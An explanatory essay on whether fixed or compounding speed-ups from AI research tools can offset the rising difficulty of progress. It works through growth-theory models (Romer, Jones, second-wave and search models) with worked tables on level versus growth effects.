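# Diminishing returns in research: can a fixed speed-up from AI tools keep pace with the rising cost of progress?

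## What research productivity is, and three meanings of a speed-up

Diminishing returns in research means that each further improvement in a technology tends to take more work than the one before. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones. Many fields have still progressed steadily because companies and governments kept adding researchers. Artificial intelligence (AI) offers another way to add research effort, through software that writes code, reads papers and runs experiments, alongside human researchers or in their place. Whether such tools can keep pace with the growing difficulty of progress depends partly on how much they speed up research, but far more on whether the speed-up stays the same size, keeps growing independently of the progress it helps to make, or grows because of that progress.

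### Effort, level and productivity

Research effort (R) is the amount of work that goes into research. For a small field, a count of researchers is an adequate measure. For larger fields, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Otherwise, a pay rise would register as extra research effort. AI work can be included in the total if it is converted into researcher-equivalents, as Tadepalli (2026) does in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

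The technology level (A) is what research has achieved so far. For a national economy it might be output per worker, and for chips the number of transistors that fit on one. For AI software a common choice is algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. One simple version of the measure uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

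Research productivity is the percentage growth in A per unit of research effort. Suppose 100 researchers raise a device's performance by 10 percent a year, and ten years later it takes 200 researchers to achieve the same yearly gain. Productivity has halved, from 0.1 percent per researcher to 0.05, though the later researchers may be just as able as the earlier ones. Productivity falls when effort rises but growth stays constant, a pattern that Bloom and colleagues found in nearly every field they examined.

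It matters a good deal whether progress is measured in percentages or in units. After ten years of 10 percent growth, a device that began at 100 units of performance has reached about 259, so the next 10 percent adds 26 units, compared with 10 at the start. Each researcher therefore contributes more units a year than before, 0.13 rather than 0.10. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this. They count an idea as a proportional improvement, call this a convenient definition, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

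An idea production function is an equation that links effort to progress. The standard form, which goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is

growth of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where growth means proportional growth and δ is a constant. The difficulty exponent β sets how fast progress gets harder as the technology advances. At zero it gets no harder; at 1, doubling the technology level halves the growth that the same team can achieve. (Papers that use the symbol φ mean 1 − β.) The parallel-work exponent λ covers a different problem, that people working at the same time duplicate one another or get in one another's way. If λ is below 1, doubling the team less than doubles the speed.

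Either exponent can lower measured productivity, and where effort and technology have risen together, it is hard to tell which is responsible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses the same equation, notes this difficulty for the economy as a whole. It also states that when research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of technology settles at λ times that rate, divided by β. With λ at 1 and β at 2, research effort growing by 4 percent a year supports progress of 2 percent a year. If effort stops growing and β is above zero, the growth rate of technology gradually falls towards zero.

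### Four shapes of progress

A technology can keep improving even as its growth rate falls towards zero. As an example, suppose four technologies all start at level 1 in year one.

The first doubles every year, reaching 128 in year eight and 32,768 in year sixteen. This is exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on a chart where equal vertical distances represent equal percentage gains.

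The second follows a power law, meaning its level is the year number raised to a fixed power, say 1.7. It is about 34 in year eight and 111 in year sixteen. It grows by 11 percent over the next year, but by year one hundred it is growing by only 1.7 percent a year. On the same chart, the line gets steadily less steep but never becomes flat, and the level eventually passes any given number.

A logarithmic path is much slower. The third technology gains one unit each time the elapsed time doubles, so it reaches 4 in year eight, 5 in year sixteen and 6 only in year thirty-two. The fourth technology plateaus. It closes half of the remaining gap to a ceiling of 5 each year, so it is at 4.97 by year eight and never reaches 5. In year sixteen the two technologies are at almost the same level, and someone looking only at those levels could not tell which one will keep rising past 5.

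Economists have often overlooked the middle of this range. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, object to treating everything below exponential growth as stagnation, and quote an earlier economist who wrote that development in that case "grinds to a halt". They show that a single formula covers exponential growth, stagnation and every power law in between. Its damping coefficient determines how quickly the growth rate falls, and equals β in the equation above when research effort is constant. Growth is then exponential if β is zero and follows a power law with exponent 1/β if β is positive. A higher β gives a flatter curve, which approaches stagnation only as β goes to infinity. The formula does not cover logarithmic growth, which arises when each equal step, rather than each doubling, takes a constant multiple of the effort needed for the last.

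The shape of the progress curve depends on how progress is measured. Tadepalli points out that the technology level has no natural units. If performance follows a power law, the number of times it has doubled follows a logarithmic path, even though the research is the same. Some papers use the second kind of scale. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), for example, measures AI capability by the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen.

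### Three kinds of speed-up

A fixed speed-up multiplies research productivity once, by a constant m. An assistant that lets a team do three times as much research, this year and every later year, is a fixed speed-up with m equal to 3. The factor applies to research as a whole, so a tool that triples the speed of programming alone has an m below 3, because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

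One kind of speed-up grows steadily because of progress outside the field that benefits. For example, a seed-breeding company's analysis software might get better each year through the work of programmers with no connection to the company. The software would keep improving even if the company's own breeding work stalled for a decade.

In a self-reinforcing speed-up, progress makes the next round of research faster. AI research is the obvious candidate, since a better AI model can help build its successor. Cunningham and colleagues call the strong form of this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test is whether the growth rate rises as the technology level rises when every outside input, including human labour and computing power, is held fixed. A "software intelligence explosion" is the same thing in AI, with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers held constant.

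The three meanings are easy to confuse because all of them look like acceleration at first. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) treat the initial speed-up from automation and any later acceleration as separate questions, and they stress that a feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. In reply to the statistician I. J. Good, Cunningham and colleagues argue that a machine able to design better machines would not bring an intelligence explosion if better designs got harder to find quickly enough. Good missed this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that such a machine would "unquestionably" bring one. In Burtsev's mathematical model, higher baseline research productivity makes progress faster without affecting whether the progress feeds on itself, so fast progress is weak evidence of a self-reinforcing process.

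The difference matters in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers the speed of progress over one year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a constant amount of help could not sustain that pace. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries faster, and the human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the boost from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the same rate of progress.

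### One example, generation by generation

Suppose each generation of a technology doubles performance and takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If a team of fixed size takes 12 months to develop the first generation, then without AI tools it will take 18 months for the second, 27 for the third and more than 40 for the fourth.

The table shows how many months each generation takes when the team has tools, under three assumptions about those tools. In the last two rows, the tools give no advantage at first and improve each time the team finishes a generation.

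| Tools | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.75 | 158.25 |
| Fixed threefold speed-up | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 20.25 | 52.75 |
| Improve 1.5-fold per generation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Improve twofold per generation | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 3.80 | 36.61 |

The team with the fixed speed-up finishes its first three generations in 19 months, but the fourth takes 13.5 months, longer than the first took with no tools. Each generation still takes 1.5 times as long as the one before it, as it did before the tools arrived. Even so, after five generations this team is seven months ahead of the team whose tools improve 1.5-fold with each generation, and it falls behind only during the sixth. Anyone comparing the two teams in the first four years would probably misjudge which one will be ahead in the long run.

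A little algebra shows what the fixed speed-up has and has not altered. Without tools, the first n generations take 24 × (1.5^n − 1) months in all. Turning that round gives performance after t months, relative to the start:

performance = (1 + t/24)^1.7

The exponent is log 2 divided by log 1.5, or about 1.71. It depends only on how much each generation improves performance and how much more effort it takes than the last. In the notation used earlier, β is about 0.58, and the exponent is 1/β. A threefold speed-up replaces t with 3t, so the formula becomes (1 + t/8)^1.7, with the same exponent. In the long run, the team with tools has about 6.5 times the performance of the team without them at any given date, a lead of 2.7 generations that never gets bigger. Economists call this kind of one-time gain a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which makes the path permanently steeper.

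If tools improve 1.5-fold per generation, they exactly cancel the rising cost, and progress is exponential. Each generation then takes a year, so 1.5-fold per generation is the same as 1.5-fold per year, and the source of the improvement doesn't matter. At other rates it does. If the tools double every calendar year because of work done elsewhere, the time per generation falls to about seven months and stays there, so progress is faster but still exponential. If the tools double with every generation, each generation brings the next doubling sooner, and the generations keep getting shorter.

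If feedback is weak and tools improve only 1.2-fold per generation, successive generations take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, and the times keep lengthening without limit. Progress still follows a power law, but a steeper one, with an exponent of about 3.1. If outside work instead improved the tools 1.2-fold a year, the time per generation would settle at 27 months.

The returns to research (r) are the number of times research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In these self-reinforcing cases, progress speeds up by itself when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Davidson and colleagues add up effort over time, so 200 people working for a year count for twice as much as 100. In the example, cumulative effort soon grows about 1.5-fold per generation, so tools that also improve 1.5-fold give an r of 1. The 1.2-fold tools give about 0.45, and the twofold tools about 1.7.

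In the twofold case, each generation takes three quarters of the time of the one before. The series 12 + 9 + 6.75 and so on adds up to 48 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces this arithmetic to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then after six months. Yudkowsky's intervals halve because each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. In the twofold case, each generation takes more work than the last, so the times still shrink, but more slowly.

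This is only arithmetic, and by the twentieth generation it would give the team a day and a half to double the performance of something already half a million times better than what it started with. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics prevent this from continuing indefinitely, though he suspects that the limits lie far beyond human abilities. Delays would limit it sooner, because in Burtsev's model an improvement takes time to produce better research tools, and that delay caps the rate of acceleration however productive the research becomes. Near a final limit, the rising difficulty of each step outweighs any bounded gain from the tools, and the self-reinforcement fades. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect r to fall below 1 eventually, so a period of accelerating growth is always the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

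## Growth theory: what a fixed speed-up does when progress gets harder

In the generation-by-generation example, the team with the threefold speed-up ended up permanently ahead, but its long-run percentage growth was hardly faster than that of the team with no tools. That result depends on each generation being harder than the last. If the difficulty had stayed the same, the tools would have made progress three times as fast forever. Economists have disagreed since the 1990s about which case better describes a whole economy. The equations from this debate show how much a fixed speed-up helps and how soon its effect on growth fades.

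### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

Modern growth theory starts from a peculiarity of ideas. Only one worker at a time can use a given computer, but any number can use the code for a spreadsheet once somebody has written it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and not on the stock per person. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built this into a model in which companies pay for research because a patent lets them profit from the result. The technology level A is a count of designs for new products. Each year researchers add δ · R · A new designs, where R is the amount of trained labour in research and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives

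growth of A = δ · R

so a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth, indefinitely.

Existing designs enter the formula because researchers build on earlier work. Romer compared an engineer working today with one who had the same amount of education a hundred years ago. The modern engineer gets more done because of what others have worked out since. Romer also assumed that this advantage grows in exact proportion to the stock of designs, so that ten times as much knowledge makes each researcher ten times as productive at adding to it. He acknowledged how much depended on this assumption, describing unlimited growth in the model as "more like an assumption than a result". He wrote that this kind of theory could not determine whether research opportunities were petering out, which was a question for evidence. In 1990 he saw no sign of it in recent history, and the proportional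 form was also convenient to work with.

In Romer's model, a fixed speed-up raises the growth rate permanently. If tools doubled research productivity, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would grow at 4 percent instead. After a century it would be 50 times as productive as at the start, rather than seven times.

Extra researchers have the same effect in the model as better tools, so if research effort doubles every 13 years, growth should too, rising from 2 percent to 4, then to 8, and to 32 percent after half a century. The share of American workers engaged in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993, according to Jones (2002). Yet income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady 2 percent or so a year for 150 years, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021). Jones first made this objection in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*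 (1995), which argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted Romer's prediction and proposed a modified model.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, similarly tested a related family of models, in which investment in physical capital drives growth. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from just over 4 percent of national output to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, while growth rates, if anything, fell. Across a sample of rich countries, a permanent rise of one percentage point in the investment rate lifted growth for about six years and left output per person roughly 1 percent higher. Although this evidence concerns capital rather than research, it is a measured case of a permanent change raising growth only temporarily.

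Jones's replacement for Romer's equation is the idea production function introduced earlier:

growth of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for rising difficulty. The constant δ only sets the units, so counting researchers in thousands changes δ alone. Romer's version is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries still help researchers add further units of technology, but by less than Romer assumed. If β is above 1, earlier discoveries on balance make each further unit harder to add. Jones estimates β for the American economy at about 3, well above 1.

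Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. The growth is endogenous because research inside the economy produces it. But its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort can keep rising, and ultimately on population growth, which the model takes as given. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out how narrow Romer's case is. With a constant number of researchers, any positive β makes growth die away, and a negative β makes it accelerate until technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, concedes that Romer's predictions could still be roughly right if β were close enough to zero.

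### When research effort stays constant

Suppose a fixed number of researchers carries on indefinitely. The growth rate of A^β is β times the growth rate of A. Each year A^β therefore rises by β · A^β · δ · R^λ · A^(−β), and the two powers of A cancel. What remains, βδR^λ, is the same every year. If the technology starts at A0, then after t years

A^β = A0^β + βδR^λt

The level A follows a power law because it is a linearly growing quantity raised to the power 1/β. With a β of 3.1, A grows roughly as the cube root of time.

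Jones derives a more general form in which research effort can vary from year to year and the last term sums that effort over time. When λ is 1, only total effort matters, so 100 researchers working for twenty years get as far as 200 working for ten.

A fixed speed-up raises effective effort from R to mR. This makes the last term in the equation m^λ times as large, just as if m^λ times as many years had passed. If λ is 1 and m is 2, a field reaches in ten years the level it would otherwise have reached in twenty.

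This treats a tool with an m of 2 as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, including the duplicated work they would add. A tool that lets the same people work twice as fast might add no duplication, and research would then go the full m times faster. The two cases are the same when λ is 1.

If g0 is the growth rate at the start, the growth rate after t years is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + βg0t)

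When t is large, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so the two g0s cancel and growth is close to 1/(βt). That expression doesn't depend on the number of researchers or on m. The speed-up therefore has a lasting effect on the level, but its effect on the growth rate approaches zero.

For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1 with λ at 1, and that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. These figures correspond to technology growing at 1.72 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth falls to 0.47 percent after 50 years and 0.27 percent after 100. If new tools also double research productivity on the day the number stops rising, growth jumps to 3.44 percent but is back at 1.72 percent within ten years. It is 0.54 percent after 50 years and 0.29 percent after 100. By then the tools have made the economy 22 percent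 more productive than it would have been without them, but it is growing only very slightly faster.

A shrinking research workforce is worse, because it limits the total amount of research that will ever be done. Jones shows that if birth rates stay too low to replace the population, technology approaches a ceiling, even in Romer's model. If research effort falls by 1 percent a year from the same starting point, the ceiling is 1.81 times the initial level. Tools that double research productivity raise the ceiling to 2.21 times but do not remove it.

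### When research effort keeps growing

For most of modern history, research effort has grown at a yearly rate n, which is about 5.3 percent if effort doubles every 13 years. Rising effort raises the growth rate of technology by a proportion λn each year, while rising difficulty lowers it by a proportion equal to β times the growth rate. The two effects balance when growth equals λn/β, the long-run rate already mentioned, written g*. Here it is 5.3 divided by 3.1, or 1.72 percent. Whenever growth is above g*, difficulty rises faster than effort can offset, and growth slows.

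That is what happens after a fixed speed-up. Growth jumps from g* to m^λ times g* on the first day, and then falls back according to

1/g(t) = (1/g*) · [1 − (1 − m^(−λ)) · e^(−λnt)]

The derivation is easier with 1/g than with g, because the gap between 1/g and 1/g* closes at the constant rate λn. At the start, the square bracket equals m^(−λ), which gives the initial jump in growth. Over time, the exponential term shrinks toward zero, the bracket approaches 1, and growth returns to g*.

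The period of faster growth permanently raises the level of A. Jones shows that when growth is steady, A is proportional to R^(λ/β), so multiplying effective effort by m makes A higher by a factor of m^(λ/β) in the long run. The table applies the two formulas to a doubling and a tenfold increase in research productivity. Its levels are relative to an economy that never gets the tools and grows at 1.7 percent throughout.

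| Years since the speed-up | Growth, m = 2 | Level, m = 2 | Growth, m = 10 | Level, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 1.00 | 17.2% | 1.00 |
| 13 | 2.3% | 1.14 | 3.1% | 1.73 |
| 26 | 2.0% | 1.20 | 2.2% | 1.94 |
| 52 | 1.8% | 1.24 | 1.8% | 2.06 |
| Long run | 1.7% | 1.25 | 1.7% | 2.10 |

Doubling research productivity eventually makes the economy about 25 percent more productive, and a tenfold increase makes it about 2.1 times as productive. The extra growth from the tenfold increase fades sooner, because researchers working ten times as fast reach the harder problems earlier. Half of it is gone in less than two years, compared with just under eight years for a doubling.

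The gain can also be measured in time. The economy without tools would eventually reach the higher level as well, and dividing the logarithm of the level gain by g* gives the wait:

years gained = ln(m) / n

The result doesn't depend on β or λ. Doubling research productivity gives a field the effective effort today that it would otherwise have had in 13 years, and once the initial burst of progress fades, the field stays 13 years ahead permanently. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, or 43 years. The lead builds gradually, and 13 years after a doubling it is only about seven and a half years.

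These long-run results are more reliable than the estimates of the separate exponents, because a record of steady growth and rising effort determines only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 0.5, the same record would imply a β of 1.55, and doubling research effort would still bring a long-run gain of 25 percent, or 13 years of progress. But growth would at first jump to 2.4 percent instead of 3.4, and the extra growth would take 20 years to halve.

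The same speed-up can look quite different in percentages and in years. Jones estimates a β of about 0.2 for the number of transistors on a chip, which grew by 35 percent a year for decades. At those values, doubling research productivity eventually makes chips 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be, compared with a gain of 25 percent for the economy. But chip density was already doubling every two years, so the gain in time is ten years, somewhat less than the economy's 13.

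How long a boost to growth lasts depends on λn, which equals β times the long-run growth rate. Jones works through an economy whose growth rate starts at 2 percent and is falling toward 1 percent. It reaches the halfway point, 1.5 percent, in 14 years if β is 3, but takes 203 years if β is 0.2. Over a human lifetime, the second economy would look much like Romer's. A boost can still fade quickly with a low β if growth is very rapid, as it is for chips, where the same formula gives about six years.

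### How much a level effect can amount to

Jones estimates that most American growth since 1950 has come from level effects. Income per person grew by 2% a year, and he attributes 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people doing research, 0.5 to longer schooling and 0.2 to the larger share of the population in work. He attributes another 0.3 to a better allocation of resources, for example as discrimination kept fewer women and Black Americans out of jobs that suited them. The remaining 0.3 came from population growth, the only permanent source of growth in his model.

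Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He uses a provisional figure for better allocation and assumes that doubling research effort raises technology by about 26 percent, which is close to what a β of 3.1 implies. The figures could change considerably without altering the main finding that a series of one-time gains can supply most of a country's growth for half a century.

Schooling is a useful comparison for AI tools because it is also a kind of fixed speed-up. In one of Jones's examples, each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive. If researchers always get 20 years of it, they are more productive than people without schooling by a constant factor. Schooling raised growth in the twentieth century because the average kept rising, by slightly less than a year per decade. Each extra year had a level effect, and the effects overlapped. By the 1990s, American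 educational attainment was levelling off. The shares of people in research and in work cannot rise for ever either. If all these sources of growth run out, growth in Jones's model falls from 2 percent a year to 0.3 percent.

Successive AI models could work the same way, with each release adding a level effect before the growth from the last one has faded. Growth would stay high as long as releases kept coming and each brought a large enough improvement.

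Jones suggests that the number of researchers in the world might increase threefold or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop, which would raise income per person by 44 or 91 percent in the long run. If half of that gain arrived within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. AI tools with an m of 3 or 7 across the whole of research would have the same long-run effect. More of the benefit could come sooner, because the tools could arrive much faster than the extra scientists could be trained.

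### Tools that keep improving

Suppose the tools get better at a steady rate q because of work done outside the field. Effective research effort then grows at n + q instead of n, and long-run growth becomes λ(n + q)/β. The improvement adds λq/β to the growth rate for as long as it continues. (If the field's own progress is what improves the tools, q need not stay constant, and growth can speed up by itself.)

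Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion about AI research assistants. A one-time gain puts the economy on a higher path but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate, while a gain that compounds does. They also describe two other kinds of one-time change that would raise growth permanently. First, an assistant that let each researcher draw on more of others' discoveries could lower β. Cutting β from 3.1 to 2.6 would lift long-run growth from 1.72 to 2.05 percent if effort kept growing as before. The second change, which they consider more transformative, is a lasting improvement in picking out useful ideas from the vast number of possible combinations of existing ones. In the model they use, growth would then accelerate without limit.

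If the number of researchers stops rising, better tools have to do the whole job that extra people used to do. To hold growth at a rate g they must improve at

q = βg/λ

For growth of 1.72 percent and a β of 3.1, the tools have to raise research productivity by 5.3 percent a year. That means doubling it every 13 years, for a sixteenfold gain after 52 years. No fixed m can match this indefinitely, though a large one delays the slowdown.

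It would take much less to offset the recent slowdown in hiring. Jones reports that the number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If the lower American rate were permanent, long-run growth in his model would fall by the same proportion, nearly two fifths. In either case, tools that improved by an extra 1.3 percent a year would offset the decline. At that rate, they would take more than 50 years to double research productivity.

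Research tools were improving long before AI. Jones lists computers, lasers and the internet among the inventions that have automated parts of research over the past century. American growth did not rise as a result, though he allows that it might have slowed without them. Estimates of β based on researcher numbers or research spending leave this improvement out. If the older tools were raising research productivity by 2 percent a year, effective effort was growing by 7.3 percent a year, not 5.3, and β must be about 4.3 to account for the same growth in technology. A doubling of research productivity would then raise the level of technology by 18 percent, equivalent to nine and a half years of growth, instead of 25 percent, equivalent to 13 years. AI would also have to improve research tools by more than the usual 2 percent a year before it raised growth at all.

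### The rival theory: more products

Jones's model implied that research subsidies could not change the long-run growth rate and that living standards could not keep rising exponentially without population growth. Some economists were unhappy with these implications, and around 1998 Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others proposed what economists now call second-wave endogenous growth models. In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) addressed the same puzzle as Jones, that growth in rich countries had stagnated or declined even as research increased, but explained it differently.

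In these models, research does not get harder. It spreads out. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and that ten researchers can improve a product by 2 percent a year indefinitely. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers. The larger market also has room for twice as many products, because companies prefer to launch something of their own that they can patent. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2 percent a year. National statistics would show twice the research effort and the same growth in efficiency, as though research productivity had halved, when in fact no researcher's task had become any more difficult. If B is the number of product lines, then

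growth of efficiency in each line = δ · R / B

This is Romer's equation again, applied to each product instead of to the whole economy.

If tools double the productivity of every researcher and the number of products stays the same, ten people do the work of twenty, and each product improves by 4 percent a year instead of 2, permanently. The fixed speed-up then has a growth effect, as in Romer's model. But if cheaper research led companies to launch twice as many products, the effective research effort on each would return to its original level. Consumers would get a one-time gain from the wider choice.

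Jones objects that the theory requires two conditions to hold exactly, while Romer's required only one. β must be zero within each product line, and the number of lines must rise in exact proportion to population. If the number of lines rises more slowly than population, research effort per line grows and growth rates keep rising, as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, effort per line shrinks, and only population growth can sustain economic growth in the long run, as in the semi-endogenous model.

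The most direct way to test the theories against each other is to follow individual products. If β is zero within a product line, constant effort should keep it improving at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues ran this test, partly with the second-wave models in mind, and found that keeping up the pace of improvement in chips, crops and medicine took more and more research. That looks like strong evidence for Jones, but Philip Trammell relays a reply in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Each product may well get harder to improve, but entrepreneurs may then replace it with a new one that still has easy improvements left. The number of product lines could then stay in proportion to population even as each line became harder to improve. This rescues the theory but somewhat weakens the case for a permanent boost from tools. Faster research would presumably exhaust each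 product sooner, so growth would stay higher only if replacements also came along sooner.

*Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* (Laincz and Peretto, 2006) offers some support for second-wave theory, using American data for 1964 to 2001. The total number of research workers increased, but the number per establishment showed no long-run trend, as the theory requires. However, an establishment is a single workplace, so it is a loose proxy for a product line. One factory may make dozens of products, and a hundred shops may sell the same ones.

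The share of Americans doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, which counts against the theory. If the number of products grows in proportion to population, population growth should leave research effort per product unchanged, but a larger share of people in research should raise it. The tripling should therefore have raised the growth rate permanently, but the rate did not rise. The two findings cover different periods and measure different things, so they do not directly contradict each other.

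Trammell has found a more basic problem, which he calls excess variety. If growth in each product depends on the number of researchers working on it, a country could grow faster by concentrating its researchers on fewer products. Most second-wave models also allow large enough quantities of the old products to make up for the missing variety. In almost all of them, a country that shrank its range of products quickly enough could therefore achieve unlimited output in almost no time. Trammell finds this hard to believe, partly because any government or large company could have tried it already. His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long decline in research productivity.

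According to Trammell, only Young's original model escapes the problem, because it assumes that extra researchers add very little to the rate at which a given product improves. He describes progress in that model as following the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the formula uses plain headcounts, going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 raises the rate of progress by about 5 percent. Doubling research productivity would then permanently raise growth, but only slightly, from 2 percent a year to 2.1 percent.

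After a one-time improvement in tools, economists could in principle tell the theories apart within a generation. Under the semi-endogenous model with a β of 3.1, growth that doubled to 3.4 percent would fall to 2.3 percent after 13 years and 2.0 percent after 26. In a second-wave model where extra effort per product has its full effect, the increase would last. The test works only if the tools stop improving after they arrive, because continued improvement would keep growth high under either theory.

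## Search theory: why discoveries get more expensive, and whether AI could change that

The growth models above use the difficulty exponent β, estimated at 3.1 for the American economy, to describe how quickly research gets harder. They don't explain why it does, and the reason matters for AI. If the reason is that researchers have to sift through more failures, a tool that sifts faster provides a fixed speed-up, and its effect on growth fades. If the reason is that nobody can learn enough to reach the frontier, a tool that does the learning might lower β itself. Growth would then stay higher for as long as research effort kept rising.

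### Research as repeated draws

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) sought to explain why American patenting and productivity growth both stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw techniques at random from a pool and industry uses only the best one found so far, so a new draw is a breakthrough only if it beats all the earlier ones.

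After K draws from an unchanging pool, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, whatever the pool contains. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to the weather. After K days of temperature readings in a stable climate, the chance that today is the hottest so far is 1 in K. A laboratory that makes the same number of draws every year therefore sets about one record every 20 years after 20 years, and one every 40 years after 40. Records keep coming at a steady rate only if the total number of draws grows by a constant percentage each year. In Kortum's model, people keep paying for this search despite the worsening odds because a growing economy makes each patent more valuable.

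The size of each breakthrough depends on the upper tail of the distribution of techniques, which describes how common exceptionally good ones are. In a heavy, or Pareto, tail, the chance that a draw exceeds a level x is x^(−β). With β at 3.1, about 12 percent of the draws that beat any given level are at least twice as good as that level. This share is the same for primitive and advanced technologies, so the average breakthrough is always the same percentage improvement. Kortum (1994) proves in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the theory, that only the Pareto family has this property.

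The best of K draws will typically be at the level that a single draw has a 1 in K chance of beating. Setting A^(−β) equal to 1/K gives

A = K^(1/β)

If R researchers make one draw each per year, K grows at the rate R/K, and A grows at 1/β times that rate. Since K equals A^β,

growth of A = (1/β) · R · A^(−β)

This is the same idea production function as before, with λ = 1. The pool of techniques determines the difficulty exponent, which is higher when excellent techniques are rarer.

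In a thin, or exponential, tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−θx), where θ is a constant, and the same reasoning gives

A = ln(K)/θ

The table compares the two cases, with β = 3 and θ = 1. It shows the gains from increasing the total number of draws tenfold.

| Draws so far | Best so far, heavy tail | Gain from tenfold draws | Best so far, thin tail | Gain from tenfold draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
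| 1,000 | 10 | 115% | 6.9 | 33% |
| 1 million | 100 | 115% | 13.8 | 17% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 115% | 20.7 | 11% |

With a heavy tail, taking m times as many draws always multiplies the technology level by m^(1/β), whereas with a thin tail it adds a fixed amount, ln(m)/θ, which is a smaller percentage gain as the level rises. No single β describes the thin-tailed case, because the difficulty exponent after K draws is 1 + ln K, which keeps rising and is about 15 after a million draws. Technology then grows only linearly when the number of draws grows exponentially, and logarithmically when the number of researchers is constant.

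Even if the tail is heavy, its thickness is uncertain. Kortum noted that studies relating productivity to accumulated research generally estimated 1/β to be below 0.1, or β above 10. Doubling the number of draws would then raise technology by at most 7 percent, compared with 25 percent at a β of 3.1.

### Faster search or a better pool

Suppose a program can discard nine out of ten candidate drugs before anyone tests them, without losing any good ones. Each laboratory test is then as productive as ten were before, so m is 10, and the gain is a level effect. With a β of 3.1 and no extra researchers, sustaining growth of 1.72 percent a year would require the share of candidates that pass the filter to fall tenfold every 43 years, from one in ten to one in a hundred and then one in a thousand.

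*Innovation as a search process*, a set of lecture notes on Kortum's model, argues against assuming an unchanging pool of candidate designs, because researchers learn from progress. An engineer who knows the current best design does not try fifty-year-old ones. The notes therefore assume that the worst candidate anyone would consider is always a fixed fraction of the current best. The odds of a breakthrough then stay the same, and a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth, as in Romer's model. Kortum's 1997 model also lets research improve the pool.

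The floor of the pool can also rise more slowly than the best technique. If it rises by half a percent for every one percent rise in the best technique, the difficulty exponent is half what it would be with a fixed pool. Estimates of β from historical data already include the effect of human researchers raising the floor as they learn, so AI would lower β only if it raised the floor by more for each advance than human experience does. An AI system that raised the floor once by 10 percent would increase the rate of breakthroughs by 34 percent at a β of 3.1, but it would leave the exponent unchanged.

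### Ideas as combinations of ingredients

Charles Jones was uneasy about having to assume a heavy tail, and he thought Kortum's model left out an important point, that new ideas often combine old ones. In Jones's model, an idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, and thirty make more than a billion. Most are useless, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have given chicken ice cream as an example.

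The number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for the thin tail of an exponential distribution. The best of K draws from that distribution rises with ln K, and N ingredients can be combined into K = 2^N recipes, so ln K is proportional to N. The technology level is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. If that number grows by 2 percent a year, so does the technology level.

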